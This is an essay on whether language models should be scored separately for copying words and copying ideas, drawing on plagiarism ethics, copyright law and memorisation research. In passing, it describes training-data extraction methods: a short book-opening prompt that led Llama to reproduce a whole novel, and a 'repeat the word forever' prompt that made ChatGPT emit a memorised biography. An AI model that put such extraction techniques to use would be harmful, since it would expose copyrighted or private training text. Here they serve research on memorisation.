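# Copying words and copying ideas: should language models be scored separately for verbatim and idea-level reuse of training text?

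## Copying words, copying ideas, and what language models memorise

Plagiarism is the use of someone else's words, ideas or results in a way that implies they are one's own. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from huge collections of other people's text, and they sometimes reproduce passages of it word for word. Researchers have been counting these passages for years, and courts have recently started to as well. But a model can also restate a particular source in new wording or reuse its central idea, and a count of matching words will miss both.

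The definition above follows *Plagiarism in research* (Helgesson and Eriksson, 2015) and does not mention intent. Discussing it on a research-ethics blog, the philosopher Pär Segerdahl describes the awkward consequence that even if a colleague lets you use her text however you like, you still plagiarise if you use it in a way that implies you wrote it. On this view, plagiarism is wrong in research because it gives credit to the wrong person. This happens whether the author was cheating or just forgot the quotation marks, though cheating is worse.

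American research rules define plagiarism in much the same way. The US Department of Health and Human Services revised them in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and the *Plagiarism* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) now covers "ideas, processes, results, or words". Copying sentences and paragraphs "verbatim or nearly verbatim" counts as plagiarism if it materially misleads readers about what the author contributed. It is not plagiarism for two laboratories to describe the same standard method in nearly the same phrases.

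Copyright infringement, by contrast, is copying protected expression without a licence where no legal exception applies. Naming the source doesn't prevent infringement. Changing a few words doesn't either, because the law has never required an identical copy (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*).

Plagiarism and copyright infringement can each happen without the other. Martin (2026), in *Automated plagiarism*, gives the example of a playwright who takes dialogue from Shakespeare without crediting him. Nobody owns the copyright, so nobody can sue, but it is plagiarism. A line as famous as "To be, or not to be" would be an exception, because the audience would know who wrote it and would not be misled. Conversely, a fan site might post a living author's entire short story without permission, with her name above it and a link to her publisher. No reader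 would think the site's owner wrote the story, but the site would still infringe her copyright unless some exception applied.

### Four levels of copying

Copying comes in degrees. Suppose a study of seabirds contains this invented sentence: "Herring gulls that nest on flat roofs lay their eggs a week earlier than gulls on the cliffs, because the roofs hold the heat of the day through the night." A later text might reuse it in any of the following ways.

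| Level | What the later text has |
|---|---|
| Exact reproduction | Herring gulls that nest on flat roofs lay their eggs a week earlier than gulls on the cliffs, because the roofs hold the heat of the day through the night. |
| Near-exact reproduction | Herring gulls that nest on flat roofs lay their eggs a week earlier than cliff gulls, because the roofs hold the day's heat through the night. |
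| Paraphrase-level reuse | Warmth stored in rooftops brings town-nesting herring gulls into lay about seven days before their neighbours on the sea cliffs. |
| Idea-level reuse | Councils should start clearing gull nests from rooftops well before the coastal season opens: buildings that stay warm overnight bring breeding forward. |

A computer easily finds the near-exact version because its first fourteen words match the source's. The paraphrase shares at most two words in a row with the source, and the sentence advising councils shares at most one. Yet the paraphrase still contains the whole finding, and the sentence advising councils contains most of it.

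Whether idea-level reuse calls for a citation depends on how distinctive the idea is. Martin gives the example of a writer on evolution, who need not cite Darwin every time because everyone knows whose idea it was. But some scientists have allegedly reviewed a rival's unpublished paper, written up its finding in their own words, and stalled the review while their own version went to press. A reviewer who did that might copy none of the paper's sentences but would still have taken its most important part, the finding.

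There are no sharp boundaries between the levels. For example, Martin uses the term "paraphrasing plagiarism" for cases where a student changes some words but keeps the sequence. This falls somewhere between the near-exact gull sentence and the paraphrased one.

### How a model writes, and why some text comes back whole

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate procedure picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot produces its whole answer this way, one token at a time.

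In their essay *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, illustrate this with the opening of a fairy tale. After "once upon a", a model might give "time" a probability of 95 per cent and "midnight" a little of the rest, because Poe's "The Raven" begins "Once upon a midnight dreary".

For a long passage to come back, the original token has to win at every step. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it:

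P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Many systems draw the next token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers. If the original token has a probability of 0.5 at each step, the chance of getting fifty original tokens in a row is about one in a quadrillion. At 0.95 per step it is roughly 8 per cent, and at 0.999 it is 95 per cent. So a model that outputs fifty consecutive tokens from a book with any regularity must assign very high probabilities to that book's wording. Under "greedy" decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the model reproduces the passage every time as long as the original token is the most likely one at each step.

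Language models can reproduce some books almost verbatim. Lemley and Cooper gave the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta has released for anyone to download. At each step, the model gave the next token of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* a very high probability, and it output the novel's text. From a short snippet of the opening, it reproduced the entire 304-page book with a 99.2 per cent match. Most of the differences were in formatting, or were American spellings where the reference copy had British ones.

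Then they tried the same thing with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in the training data, and got no passage close to the original. The model wrote plausible new prose, but it named the narrator as James Stark, known as Sandman Slim, when the prompt had contained neither name. A test that counts matching words would correctly find no verbatim copying here, but it would miss that the model had reproduced something of Kadrey's book.

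Nobody can fully explain why a model memorises one book and not another, but repetition is the best-established part of the explanation. Quotations and copies of *Harry Potter* appear all over the internet, and each copy gives the model another round of training on the same words. Repetition also matters for more ordinary text. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the memorisation in email and conversational data to duplicated and templated text.

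Repetition doesn't fully explain memorisation, since models also retain some passages that appeared only a handful of times in their training data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared frequent and rare memorised passages in Pythia, a family of models with public training data and snapshots saved during training. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 exactly. For each passage, they measured how closely a training step on it matched the direction that would improve the model's prediction of it, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. In the one-billion-parameter model, memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data averaged 0.3 to 0.4, rare memorised passages about 0.25, and unmemorised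 passages about 0.18.

The more telling result was that training on other text kept pushing the weights away from the often-repeated passages, so the model needed the repeats to relearn them. The rare passages that the model retained were ones that other training barely disturbed. The numbers are rough, because they come from 32 passages per group and simulated training steps, but the result explains how a model could need a hundred copies of one paragraph and only two of another.

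Models also seem to memorise text more when its wording is unusual. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a model of 20 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, memorised documents with many rare words more than ordinary documents. The most memorised documents contained tokens that don't normally occur in English.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

People use "memorised" loosely in everyday speech, and this has caused confusion in the lawsuits against AI companies. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could, by any means, reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of that specific piece. Memorisation in this sense is a property the model acquires during training, even if it never outputs the passage.

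The other two terms describe outputs. Regurgitation happens when a model generates an exact or near-exact copy of training text, whatever the user intended. Extraction happens when the user tries to get the copy and succeeds. So every extraction is also a regurgitation, and either one shows that the model had memorised the text. In its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* presented GPT-4 outputs containing long passages from its articles. The newspaper alleges regurgitation in its complaint but, as Cooper and Grimmelmann note, does not say whether it wrote its prompts to get those passages, which would make them extractions too.

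Memorised text can stay hidden for a long time. The essay compares it to Google Books, which holds scans of complete books but shows searchers only snippets and blocks one page in every ten altogether. The blocked pages are like text that a model has memorised but never regurgitates. When researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever, it eventually stopped and produced a near-exact copy of an online biography of the fantasy writer Holly Black. The biography had been recoverable all along, but nobody had known how to extract it. A failed extraction is therefore only weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a text. Lemley and Cooper describe the frequency of regurgitation when nobody is trying to cause it as poorly understood and not often studied.

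None of these words means "infringement" or "plagiarism". A model that recites the fifty US states in alphabetical order has regurgitated something that no one can own, and Cooper and Grimmelmann list other cases that don't infringe, such as regurgitating a work that is in the public domain or that the developer has licensed. A model that reproduces a Shakespeare sonnet on request, under Shakespeare's name, has copied it exactly but hasn't plagiarised it, because the sonnet is credited to him.

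The definitions also exclude much that people might call copying. One of the essay's examples is a set of generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. Anyone would recognise the character, but no training picture shows that scene, so the pictures aren't evidence of memorisation. The *Sandman Slim* output is a similar case in prose. Other researchers use "memorisation" more broadly. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models pick up knowledge, uses the term "factual memorization" for output that has the same meaning as a training text but completely different wording. It reports that models very often learn facts without memorising verbatim any of the documents that contain them. This suggests that we can infer little from a low score for exact copying about what else a model has taken from a source.

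### Recalled text and fetched text

Verbatim output doesn't always come from training. Many chatbots and AI search tools use retrieval, which means they look up documents when a user asks a question and put them in the prompt. The model can then copy the text from the prompt without having memorised it. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) cites a complaint that CNN filed against the search company Perplexity in May 2026. The complaint describes Perplexity's browser assistant reproducing text from a paywalled article while the request to subscribe was still on the screen.

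A reader can't tell memorised text from text copied from the prompt just by looking at it, so a test of memorisation has to rule out copying from the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann show how easily such a test could go wrong. They asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* after them, and it did. It was equally good at repeating a parody they had just made up.

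The difference also matters for credit, because a system that has just fetched an article can record its source and so could name it, while recalled text has no such record. Training builds no index of sources in the weights, and there is no general way to find where in the model a given passage is stored.

### The question

Most existing tests check for copied wording. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), researchers usually quantify memorisation by matching strings of text, exactly or approximately, or by comparing how well a model predicts different texts. Large studies commonly use only exact matches because checking for approximate ones takes considerably more computing.

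One argument in the ethics of plagiarism is that copying words is often less serious than copying ideas. Bouville (2008), in *Plagiarism*, made this case for scientific writing, and suspected that copied words get so much attention partly because a computer can find them. If that is right, and if it also applies to language models, the standard tests may measure the less serious kind of copying very precisely and hardly measure the more serious kind. Should evaluations of language models therefore score verbatim and idea-level reuse separately?

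## The argument that copying words is a lesser wrong than taking ideas

Bouville, a materials scientist, thought that scientists used the word "plagiarism" for offences of very different severity, from publishing a stolen paper to pasting a few unquoted sentences into an introduction. He compared it to the word "killing", which covers both self-defence and genocide. A broad word does no harm as long as people remember these differences when they choose a punishment, but he thought that universities and funders often forgot them.

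He asked whether each of the usual reasons for condemning plagiarism still holds when the copied passage contains no original idea, and concluded that none does.

Two invented ecologists illustrate his argument. Anna copies three sentences from the introduction of an earlier paper about herring gulls nesting on roofs in many towns, the growth of their colonies and residents' complaints about the noise. Everyone who studies gulls already knows these facts. Beth takes another scientist's finding that warm roofs make gulls lay earlier and publishes it in her own words as her own discovery.

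### The usual complaints

The most common objection to plagiarism is that it hurts the original author. Beth's victim may lose citations, and with them a promotion or a prize, but Anna's victim does not, because scientists don't become known for their introductions. Bouville says he has "never heard of an endowed chair of background section". He adds that nobody would have minded if Anna had reworded the three sentences, and that she would then have had no reason to cite the earlier paper, so copying them did not deprive its author of a citation.

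The complaint that plagiarists get benefits they don't deserve leads to the same conclusion, because taking ideas can bring a larger benefit than copying words. Beth may get a job because of someone else's discovery, but Anna won't get one for copying three sentences about noisy gulls.

Readers can also lose out, because without a citation they can't trace where an idea came from or find more work on it. Bouville thinks this matters for a finding like the one Beth took, but there is little to trace in a statement the whole field takes for granted.

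Bouville has more trouble answering the objection that copying damages trust. If Anna copied her introduction, a reader may wonder what else she copied. Bouville replies that plagiarism is rare (the estimates he cites run from 0.02 to 0.2 per cent of articles), so carelessness is a much better reason to distrust a paper. He also says the suspicion depends on the rule against copying. If everyone accepted copied background, readers could infer nothing about an author's honesty from it.

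But the rule does exist, and knowingly breaking it is evidence about an author. Some evidence also links copied text to weaker work. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (Citron and Ginsparg, 2014) compared about 757,000 papers on arXiv, an online archive of research in physics, mathematics and computer science. Among the 116,490 papers with good citation data, those with more reused text tended to get fewer citations, with a strong correlation of -0.74 between the share of copied text and the median number of citations. This doesn't show that people who copy sentences also steal findings, since much of the reused text was the authors' own and a dull paper can be honest. Still, a reader can reasonably treat a copied introduction as a mild warning sign.

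The last complaint is that copying deceives readers. Bouville answers that readers have to be deceived about something in particular. They would be wrong about who did the research if Anna put her name on someone else's entire article, but when she copies three sentences, they are wrong only about who wrote those sentences. Readers don't feel betrayed when they learn that an uncredited copy-editor polished a paper's introduction. If the copied sentences changed the paper no more than a copy-editor would have, Bouville says, readers can't call one deceptive and accept the other. He admits that the copy-editor agreed to the arrangement and the plagiarised author didn't, but that gives the author, not the reader, a reason to complain.

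The comparison is clever, but it depends on what readers expect, and they know that journals employ copy-editors. Helgesson and Eriksson make the same point about expectations when they discuss research groups that paste the same description of their methods into every paper. The habit misleads nobody if all the readers know about it, but an outsider who comes across the paper may not know. Most readers of Anna's paper would assume that she or her editor wrote the introduction.

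### The argument from paraphrase

Authors are usually told to put other people's material into their own words. Bouville points out that this advice makes sense only if the words don't matter much. Nobody can reword a sonnet and still have the same sonnet. If Anna can remove the offence by spending ten minutes rewording her three sentences, it can't have been very serious. He quotes C. W. McCutchen, who called copying words "a strange crime", one that a writer can undo by substituting other words with the same meaning.

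One could object that rewording a passage forces the writer to understand it. That is a good reason to make students reword passages, but Bouville is writing about researchers, who presumably already understand the material in their introductions.

Rewording is also hard for some of them. In 2007 the physicist Yilmaz defended copied background sentences in a letter to *Nature* as "just borrowing better English". Bouville thinks an incomprehensible paper does science more harm than a copied sentence, and he doubts that native speakers deserve the advantage the rule gives them. Helgesson and Eriksson suggest that scientists who can't write English should write in their own language and pay a professional translator, but this only helps those who can afford one. They make a better point when they say that quotation marks are easy to add, since a struggling writer can then borrow good English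 and still credit the source.

### Bouville's criterion

Bouville judges how serious a case of copying is by how much proper citation would have damaged the work's claim to merit. If honest citation would have been fatal to the work, the copying was clearly plagiarism and clearly wrong. If the work would have been about as good with the citations, leaving them out is no reason to withdraw the paper or sack the author.

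*Plagiarism Detection in arXiv* (2006), the study by Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues that Citron and Ginsparg later extended, describes two doctoral theses on arXiv that show how this works. The author of one had copied two thirds of it from other people, mostly without acknowledgement. With proper citation, that material would have been in quotation marks, and it is hard to imagine a university awarding a doctorate for the rest. The other thesis contained seven sentences from somebody's lecture notes. Adding quotation marks and a reference would not reduce its value.

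Bouville's criterion also covers thefts in which no wording is copied. For example, a reviewer might rewrite a rival's unpublished finding and rush it into print. If the reviewer honestly cited the manuscript the journal had sent for review as the source of the discovery, he or she would have nothing left to claim as new.

So the criterion is what a work contributes, not whether the copied material is words or ideas. In most scientific papers, the contribution lies in the ideas.

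American regulators draw a similar line. The current federal rule covers copied sentences only if they materially mislead readers. It follows an older working definition from the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. That definition also named the unauthorised use of ideas from a grant application or a manuscript under review. Anna's three sentences would probably not mislead readers enough to count under either version.

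Bouville's own criterion can lead to a harsher judgment than he expected, though. He gives an example of excessive punishment in which a researcher lost access to funding for a year after copying a background section. According to The Embassy of Good Science's *Seven Ways to Plagiarise*, which summarises the case, the researcher was applying for a grant and had taken the section from another professor's published work. Grant reviewers read the background partly to find out whether the applicant knows the field. A year's ban may still be too much, but acknowledging that another professor wrote the section would surely have hurt the application.

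The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Plagiarism in a PhD Thesis?*, a case written for discussion, describes a doctoral candidate who admits to copying text without citation but says that it appears only in the overview of earlier research, and that the research itself is original. This is almost exactly Bouville's argument. The defence is weaker for a thesis than for a journal article, because examiners also want to know whether the candidate can survey a field.

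### What a matching string proves

Some writers have tried to define plagiarism by counting words. Irving Hexham, whom Bouville criticises, defines a plagiarist as anyone who repeatedly takes strings of more than four words from a printed work without quotation marks or an exact reference. Others have used two or three words, or seven. Bouville objects that nobody gives a reason for the number. Anyone who chose seven would have to explain why copying seven words is wrong and copying six is fine.

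The figure of seven comes from Sorokina and colleagues, who used it to search 284,834 arXiv documents for copied text and did not mean it as a definition. Their program broke each document into strings of seven consecutive words and ignored any string that at least four unconnected groups of authors had used. This excluded phrases like "this work was supported in part by", which appeared in almost 13,000 documents. The program then looked for pairs of papers in which at least four sentences shared an uncommon string.

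It found 17,621 such pairs with no author in common. Most had an innocent or fairly innocent explanation, for example that the authors had written papers together before. Filtering these out left 677 pairs.

Bouville was annoyed that *Nature* reported the result as 677 examples of possible plagiarism. In 535 of the pairs (79 per cent), the two papers shared six sentences or fewer, and in 318 they shared only four, the minimum for inclusion. Sorokina and colleagues themselves wrote that many of the isolated copied sentences were background, with no special information or style, and that the supposed victims "might not even feel victimized".

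They checked the first twenty pairs by hand and judged sixteen to be clear plagiarism. One of the four false alarms was a pair of papers that quoted the same passage from Einstein. Another was a pair by a single author whose name was spelled two ways. Of the sixteen real cases, at least three were serious, with one paper essentially a copy of another. Many of the rest were papers and theses with a borrowed introduction or survey of related work.

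Sixteen out of twenty is a good hit rate for a computer search, so Bouville goes too far in concluding that the number 677 "does not mean anything". But the list seems to have run from the largest overlap to the smallest, so the first twenty pairs were probably the worst, and the hit rate among the 318 pairs with four shared sentences could be much lower.

He also assumes, not always correctly, that a small overlap means a small theft. One paper in the study compared several methods and had taken its description of each method from a different article. Each overlap was short and would not have stood out on the list, but together they made up a large part of the paper. A search that compares papers two at a time can miss this kind of copying, although it was probably not typical. The 677 pairs involved 1,086 different papers, so most papers can't have appeared in many pairs.

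Bouville's argument is stronger on the purpose of the seven-word string, which is to flag possible plagiarism rather than define it. Sorokina and colleagues chose that length by trying different ones on 7,200 physics papers, then reading the pairs on which the settings disagreed to see which were really plagiarism. They therefore had to know what plagiarism was before they could pick a number.

An example in Mitrović's *What is (not) plagiarism* shows that copied wording can be a misleading clue to plagiarism. Mitrović was reviewing a book that contained Wikipedia's nineteen-word definition of synaesthesia without a citation, and took it for a clear case of plagiarism. The journal's editor disagreed. The book's author had copied the definition in order to reject it, putting "not" in front of Wikipedia's words. Mitrović came to agree with the editor and now calls the copying a minor copyright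 infringement, in a loose sense that has more to do with courtesy than with law.

Percentages have similar problems. Helgesson and Eriksson point out that copying a third of a page into a four-page paper would usually be a convincing case of plagiarism. But the overlap would be only about 8 per cent, so an editor who investigated nothing below 20 per cent would miss it. They add that the software is useless for finding stolen ideas and can't match an English text with a German translation.

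ArXiv uses such a search sensibly. Since 2011 it has attached a public note to papers with unusually large overlaps, and about 250 submissions a month were receiving one at the time of Citron and Ginsparg's study. In the note, arXiv says that the text overlaps with another arXiv paper but doesn't accuse anyone of plagiarism. Some authors have protested that the overlap doesn't matter because their ideas are entirely different. ArXiv keeps the note anyway because it makes no claim about their ideas.

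### When the wording is the contribution

Bouville limits his argument to academic books and articles, leaving out fiction and music, and he is mainly concerned with researchers rather than students. He also accepts that some fields value good writing, and says that copying an especially witty or beautiful passage takes some of the author's art.

His clearest contrast is between science and poetry. Someone can write badly and still be a good physicist, though not a good poet, and an experimental result stays the same in any wording, whereas a paraphrased poem becomes a different poem, or perhaps no poem at all. Habibzadeh and Shashok (2011) make the same distinction in *Plagiarism in scientific writing*. They consider textual plagiarism a serious fault in literature and the humanities, where the wording is the essence of the work. In a later reply to a critic, they write that text in science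 is "just a transfer medium for ideas".

This last claim is too simple. A historian's argument can depend heavily on how she describes an event, and even a scientific paper can contain a phrase that matters. Helgesson and Eriksson say that in principle a single word can be plagiarised, if someone invented it to name a new concept and the copier implies that she invented it herself. A search for seven-word strings would miss this, though by Bouville's criterion it could be fairly serious, because citing the source would take away the copier's credit for the term.

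### Objections to treating copied words as minor

Helgesson and Eriksson argue that copying background text is still plagiarism. Their definition treats a text as an intellectual product, just like an idea or a result, so Anna is a plagiarist.

But their disagreement with Bouville is mostly about what to call the offence, because they judge the seriousness of different cases in a similar way. They hold that plagiarism is more serious when the stolen material is more valuable, and that results are usually worth more than background because they are newer and more creative. They say that copying five to ten scattered, unimportant sentences in a five-page paper is "perhaps not" serious misconduct.

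They also give a reason that Bouville doesn't use for treating stolen results as worse. Someone who publishes another team's data as her own is pretending that a second experiment took place, so other scientists may count the same evidence twice when they combine studies in a meta-analysis. Unlike Anna's three sentences, Beth's paper could therefore mislead people about gulls, as well as about what Beth did.

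Bouville's criterion does not include intention, whereas Helgesson and Eriksson blame a deliberate cheat more than a careless copier. In *Do biomedical researchers differ in their perceptions of plagiarism across Europe?* (2022), 77.5 per cent of respondents said that intention helps decide whether copied text is plagiarism at all. Only 42.6 per cent said the same about which part of a paper the text came from, which matters most to Bouville.

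Not everyone shares Bouville's view of ideas either. In an earlier survey of researchers in Europe and China, *Perceptions of plagiarism by biomedical researchers* (2020), a third of respondents did not count using someone's ideas without credit as plagiarism. Surveys can't settle an ethical question, but this one shows that he was not just describing what scientists already believed.

Another objection is that writing takes work. Helgesson and Eriksson say that someone who copies a background section is free-riding on the "labour and phrasing skills of others", and The Embassy of Good Science describes the reading and synthesis behind such a section as intellectual effort. Bouville's best reply is to separate the work of developing ideas from the work of phrasing them. If the original author found a new way to connect fifty papers, that is an idea, and Bouville's criterion already protects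 it. The remaining work is putting familiar facts into decent sentences, for which scientists don't get much credit.

This reply mostly succeeds, but Anna did save an hour that an honest colleague would have spent writing, which is a little unfair. Bouville would have been safer saying that the usual complaints apply weakly to copied background than that they don't apply.

The philosopher Michael Dougherty starts from almost the opposite place. He has proposed a four-part test, under which academic plagiarism requires:

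- a non-trivial appropriation of words, images or formulas
- inadequate credit
- an appearance of original authorship
- a discrete item in the scholarly record, such as a published article

The list includes neither ideas nor intent. Dougherty wants editors to correct a misleading publication whatever its author intended, and to leave punishment to the institutions that investigate misconduct.

Taken at face value, this test could catch Anna and miss Beth, which would strike most people as backwards. But Dougherty is asking when a publication needs correcting, while Bouville is asking how much wrong the author has done. Bouville mentions papers that need only a two-line erratum saying that a certain sentence was a quotation, so both could agree to correct Anna's paper without harming her career. Beth's case is harder for Dougherty. A short list of things that can be copied gives editors a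 test they can apply, and stolen ideas are much harder to prove, but neither fact makes taking ideas less wrong.

Dougherty's *Disguised Academic Plagiarism* (2020) sorts the ways plagiarists hide their copying into types. Sanders (2021), in a review titled *Disguised Academic Plagiarism, by Michael V. Dougherty*, counts six, including "translation plagiarism" and "compression plagiarism", in which someone condenses a long work into a short one. This suggests a further objection to Bouville, that disguised copying is worse than open copying because it conceals the source, while a search engine can find a pasted paragraph.

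Bouville could accept nearly all of this. He quotes McCutchen's remark that copying words "creates a witness to crime, but is not necessarily crime itself", and someone who rewrites a stolen finding removes that evidence. He also expects matching software to encourage this rewriting. By his rough estimate, copying an article takes five minutes, paraphrasing it to avoid detection takes five hours, and doing the research takes five months, so a plagiarist who has to paraphrase still saves a great deal of time. But he would deny that disguise makes every case worse. If Anna rewords her three sentences about noisy gulls, she hides where she got them, but they still contain nothing that anyone needs credit for.

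*Text-Based Plagiarism in Scientific Publishing* cites Bouville's distinction and replies that it justifies neither kind of borrowing. Bouville never claimed that it did, and he says explicitly that calling some copying minor does not endorse plagiarism, just as accepting self-defence does not endorse murder.

### Scepticism about the whole norm

Bouville and these critics all assume that taking credit for someone else's discovery is wrong. Brian Frye, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, doubts that academics should enforce a rule against it.

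Frye (2016) begins *Plagiarism is Not a Crime* by describing how vague plagiarism rules are. His university tells students they are guilty of plagiarism if they borrow "ideas, organization, wording or anything else" without acknowledgement. It lets them discuss an assignment with a tutor but says the student alone must do the work, which seems to mean that they may hear advice but not use it. Frye thinks rules like these push people to cite everything, whether or not the citation helps anyone.

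Frye's main argument is economic. In standard economic theory, copyright is justified because it encourages authors to write things they otherwise wouldn't, and this benefits society more than the restrictions harm it. Academic plagiarism rules create something like an extra property right, a right to credit for every phrase, fact and idea. He argues that this right does more harm than good because it makes scholars add useless citations and stops students from learning to write by imitation. He concludes that people should ignore the rules except where the copying also infringes copyright.

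This reverses Bouville's ranking. Copyright protects wording but not ideas, so under Frye's proposal copying a long passage might still be a legal offence, while Beth could take any finding she liked.

Frye's conclusion depends on costs and benefits that are very hard to measure. Scientists share their discoveries largely in return for recognition, and if anyone else could claim those discoveries, some scientists might keep theirs secret until they had published every paper they could from them. Nobody knows how large that effect would be. Frye puts the burden of proof on the other side, complaining in *Aspirational Attribution* (2026) that two defenders of academic norms, Lemley and Ouellette, rely on faith instead of evidence. An efficiency argument also won't persuade people who object to plagiarism because it is unfair or dishonest.

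He has also called plagiarism norms "cartel rules dressed up as moral obligations", in a passage quoted on Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work. The philosopher Agnes Callard makes a similar accusation more gently. When she was six and had just arrived in New York from Hungary, her teacher asked the class for a poem. Callard wrote out a Shel Silverstein poem from memory, thinking that learning it had made it hers, and the teacher called her a thief in front of everyone.

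Callard, in *Is Plagiarism Wrong?*, argues that academics have mistaken a convention for a moral rule. She says they invented the rule because they can't legally own their ideas. She compares them to a man whose apples fall into a public road, and who shames passers-by into kissing his ring before they pick one up. Callard grants that citations sometimes help readers, but she says the anger over plagiarism is about protecting authors, since nobody gets that angry on a reader's behalf.

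She may well be right about the anger, but readers can still need citations even if the people who enforce citation rules care about something else. A doctor who finds the same drug trial published under two teams' names needs to know that there was only one trial.

Callard concedes that plagiarism is cheating, and therefore wrong, as long as universities award grades and jobs for original work. She denies only that it is wrong for any deeper reason, and thinks a system without credit would be acceptable if someone could make it work. If universities adopted one, an honest citation would no longer take anything away from a paper, and by Bouville's criterion Beth would have done no more wrong than Anna.

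## Whether the argument applies when the copier is a language model

Bouville wrote about scientists, who have careers to advance and reputations to lose. A language model has neither, and it copies without meaning to deceive anyone. A person then usually uses the text, often without suspecting that part of it comes from someone else.

Suppose a third ecologist, Carl, asks a chatbot to help him write up his own observations of gulls. It drafts an introduction containing the three sentences about noisy colonies that Anna copied. It also suggests why his roof gulls laid early, rewording the finding about warm roofs that Beth stole. Carl has read neither source. He publishes both passages, with a note that he used a chatbot.

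### What is left of the usual complaints

Despite Carl's good intentions, the scientist who discovered the effect of warm roofs misses a citation, just as she did when Beth stole the finding. Whoever wrote the three background sentences still misses almost nothing. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar case, in which a chatbot's paragraph closely follows the ideas of an obscure paper, "Smith (1975)", that the user has never heard of. They think Smith is arguably a victim, even though nobody meant to harm her.

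We can usually assume that a human plagiarist read the source, but a model might arrive at Smith's idea without drawing on her article. Earp and colleagues point out that the Bible appears so often in training data that a model is likely to reproduce it word for word, and that a well-known paper in a small field has probably influenced any output that contains its central idea. But a single obscure article has a much weaker connection to any particular output, and the model might have written the same paragraph even if Smith had never published her article. In that case the model has taken nothing from her, though a user who learns that she had the idea first should still cite her.

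We can be much surer of the source when a model copies a long passage exactly than when it reuses an idea, because it is very unlikely to match the passage by chance. In science, though, an author usually loses less when a model copies their wording than when it copies their ideas.

The complaint about undeserved credit has to be about people, since a model has no career that credit could advance. Carl may benefit, and so may the company that made the chatbot. Earp and colleagues note that he could avoid taking credit for the explanation by disclosing exactly what the chatbot wrote, but this would not help the scientist whose finding it was. They also doubt that full disclosure is practical, because a day's work on a paper can involve hundreds of prompts.

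One small part of this complaint is that Anna unfairly saved an hour by copying. That part hardly applies when the copier is a language model, because anyone who uses a chatbot saves that hour, whether its sentences are copied or new. The unfairness is therefore an objection to chatbots in general.

When a chatbot repeats an argument without naming its source, readers can miss later corrections to it. Earp and colleagues imagine that a critic, García, found a subtle error in Smith's argument in 1978 and that Müller repaired it in 1981. Someone who reads the argument in a chatbot's paragraph, without Smith's name, has no way to find either paper. Other scholars may then waste time rediscovering the error, or build on the faulty version.

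First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, provides some evidence of how often current models leave this kind of gap. In October 2026, it had thirty experts grade solutions to ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but the experts judged only four of its ten solutions to have adequate citations. ProofCouncil, a system that uses the same model, had adequate citations in seven of its ten solutions. Ten problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the difference suggests that developers can fix a good part of the problem without changing the underlying model.

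A chatbot can cite a work without having drawn on it. Martin says models generally take references from other people's bibliographies, and calls this "secondary-source plagiarism". Human scholars do it too when they cite papers they haven't opened. The scholar who compiled the bibliography gets no credit, but a correct reference is still useful to readers.

Whether reused text deceives anyone depends almost entirely on where it ends up. Someone who asks a chatbot why roof gulls lay early doesn't assume that the chatbot has observed the gulls itself. Martin suggests dividing intellectual life into a domain where credit matters, such as scientific papers, and one where it doesn't, such as brainstorming or the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. A paragraph that is harmless on Carl's screen can mislead readers once he puts it in his article. Testing only a model's output can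 therefore detect reuse, but not whether anyone will be deceived.

The table applies the four complaints to text that a person or company goes on to publish without crediting the source.

| Complaint | Exact and near-exact reproduction | Paraphrase-level reuse | Idea-level reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author loses credit | Little for routine background; a lot for a poem, or for a passage that reports a finding | Almost nothing for background; a lot for a finding | A lot if the idea is distinctive, but it may be unclear whether the model got it from this author |
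| Someone else gets undeserved credit | The user or company, for the writing and for any finding in the passage | The user or company, for any finding in the passage | The user or company, possibly for an entire discovery |
| Readers lose the trail | Slightly, because they can search for the sentence | More, because they have to search by subject | Most, because the idea may turn up in a different context |
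| Readers are deceived | About who wrote the sentences and who did any work they report | About who did any work the passage reports | About who had the idea |

In scientific writing, Bouville's ranking mostly still applies when the copier is a language model. His criterion ignores intention, so it doesn't matter that the model has none. The criterion is much less useful for deciding who is to blame.

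### Who is the plagiarist?

In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* (October 2025), the Stanford law professors Lemley and Ouellette say critics who call generative AI a "plagiarism machine" may be right, though not in the way the critics mean. Models rarely copy expression closely enough to infringe copyright, but they get their ideas from somewhere and are bad at identifying where. Lemley and Ouellette therefore think users who publish AI-assisted work have a duty to make a good-faith effort to find the underlying sources. They don't think saying "I used AI" is enough, because it gives the original authors no credit and doesn't distinguish a scholar who had a chatbot correct typos from one who had it compose a paper's thesis.

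*Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* (2025) also separates three kinds of harm that people tend to conflate. Copyright protects the economic incentive to create new works. Rules against plagiarism protect honesty about where material came from. Scholars also have norms of quality, such as checking their claims and knowing the relevant literature.

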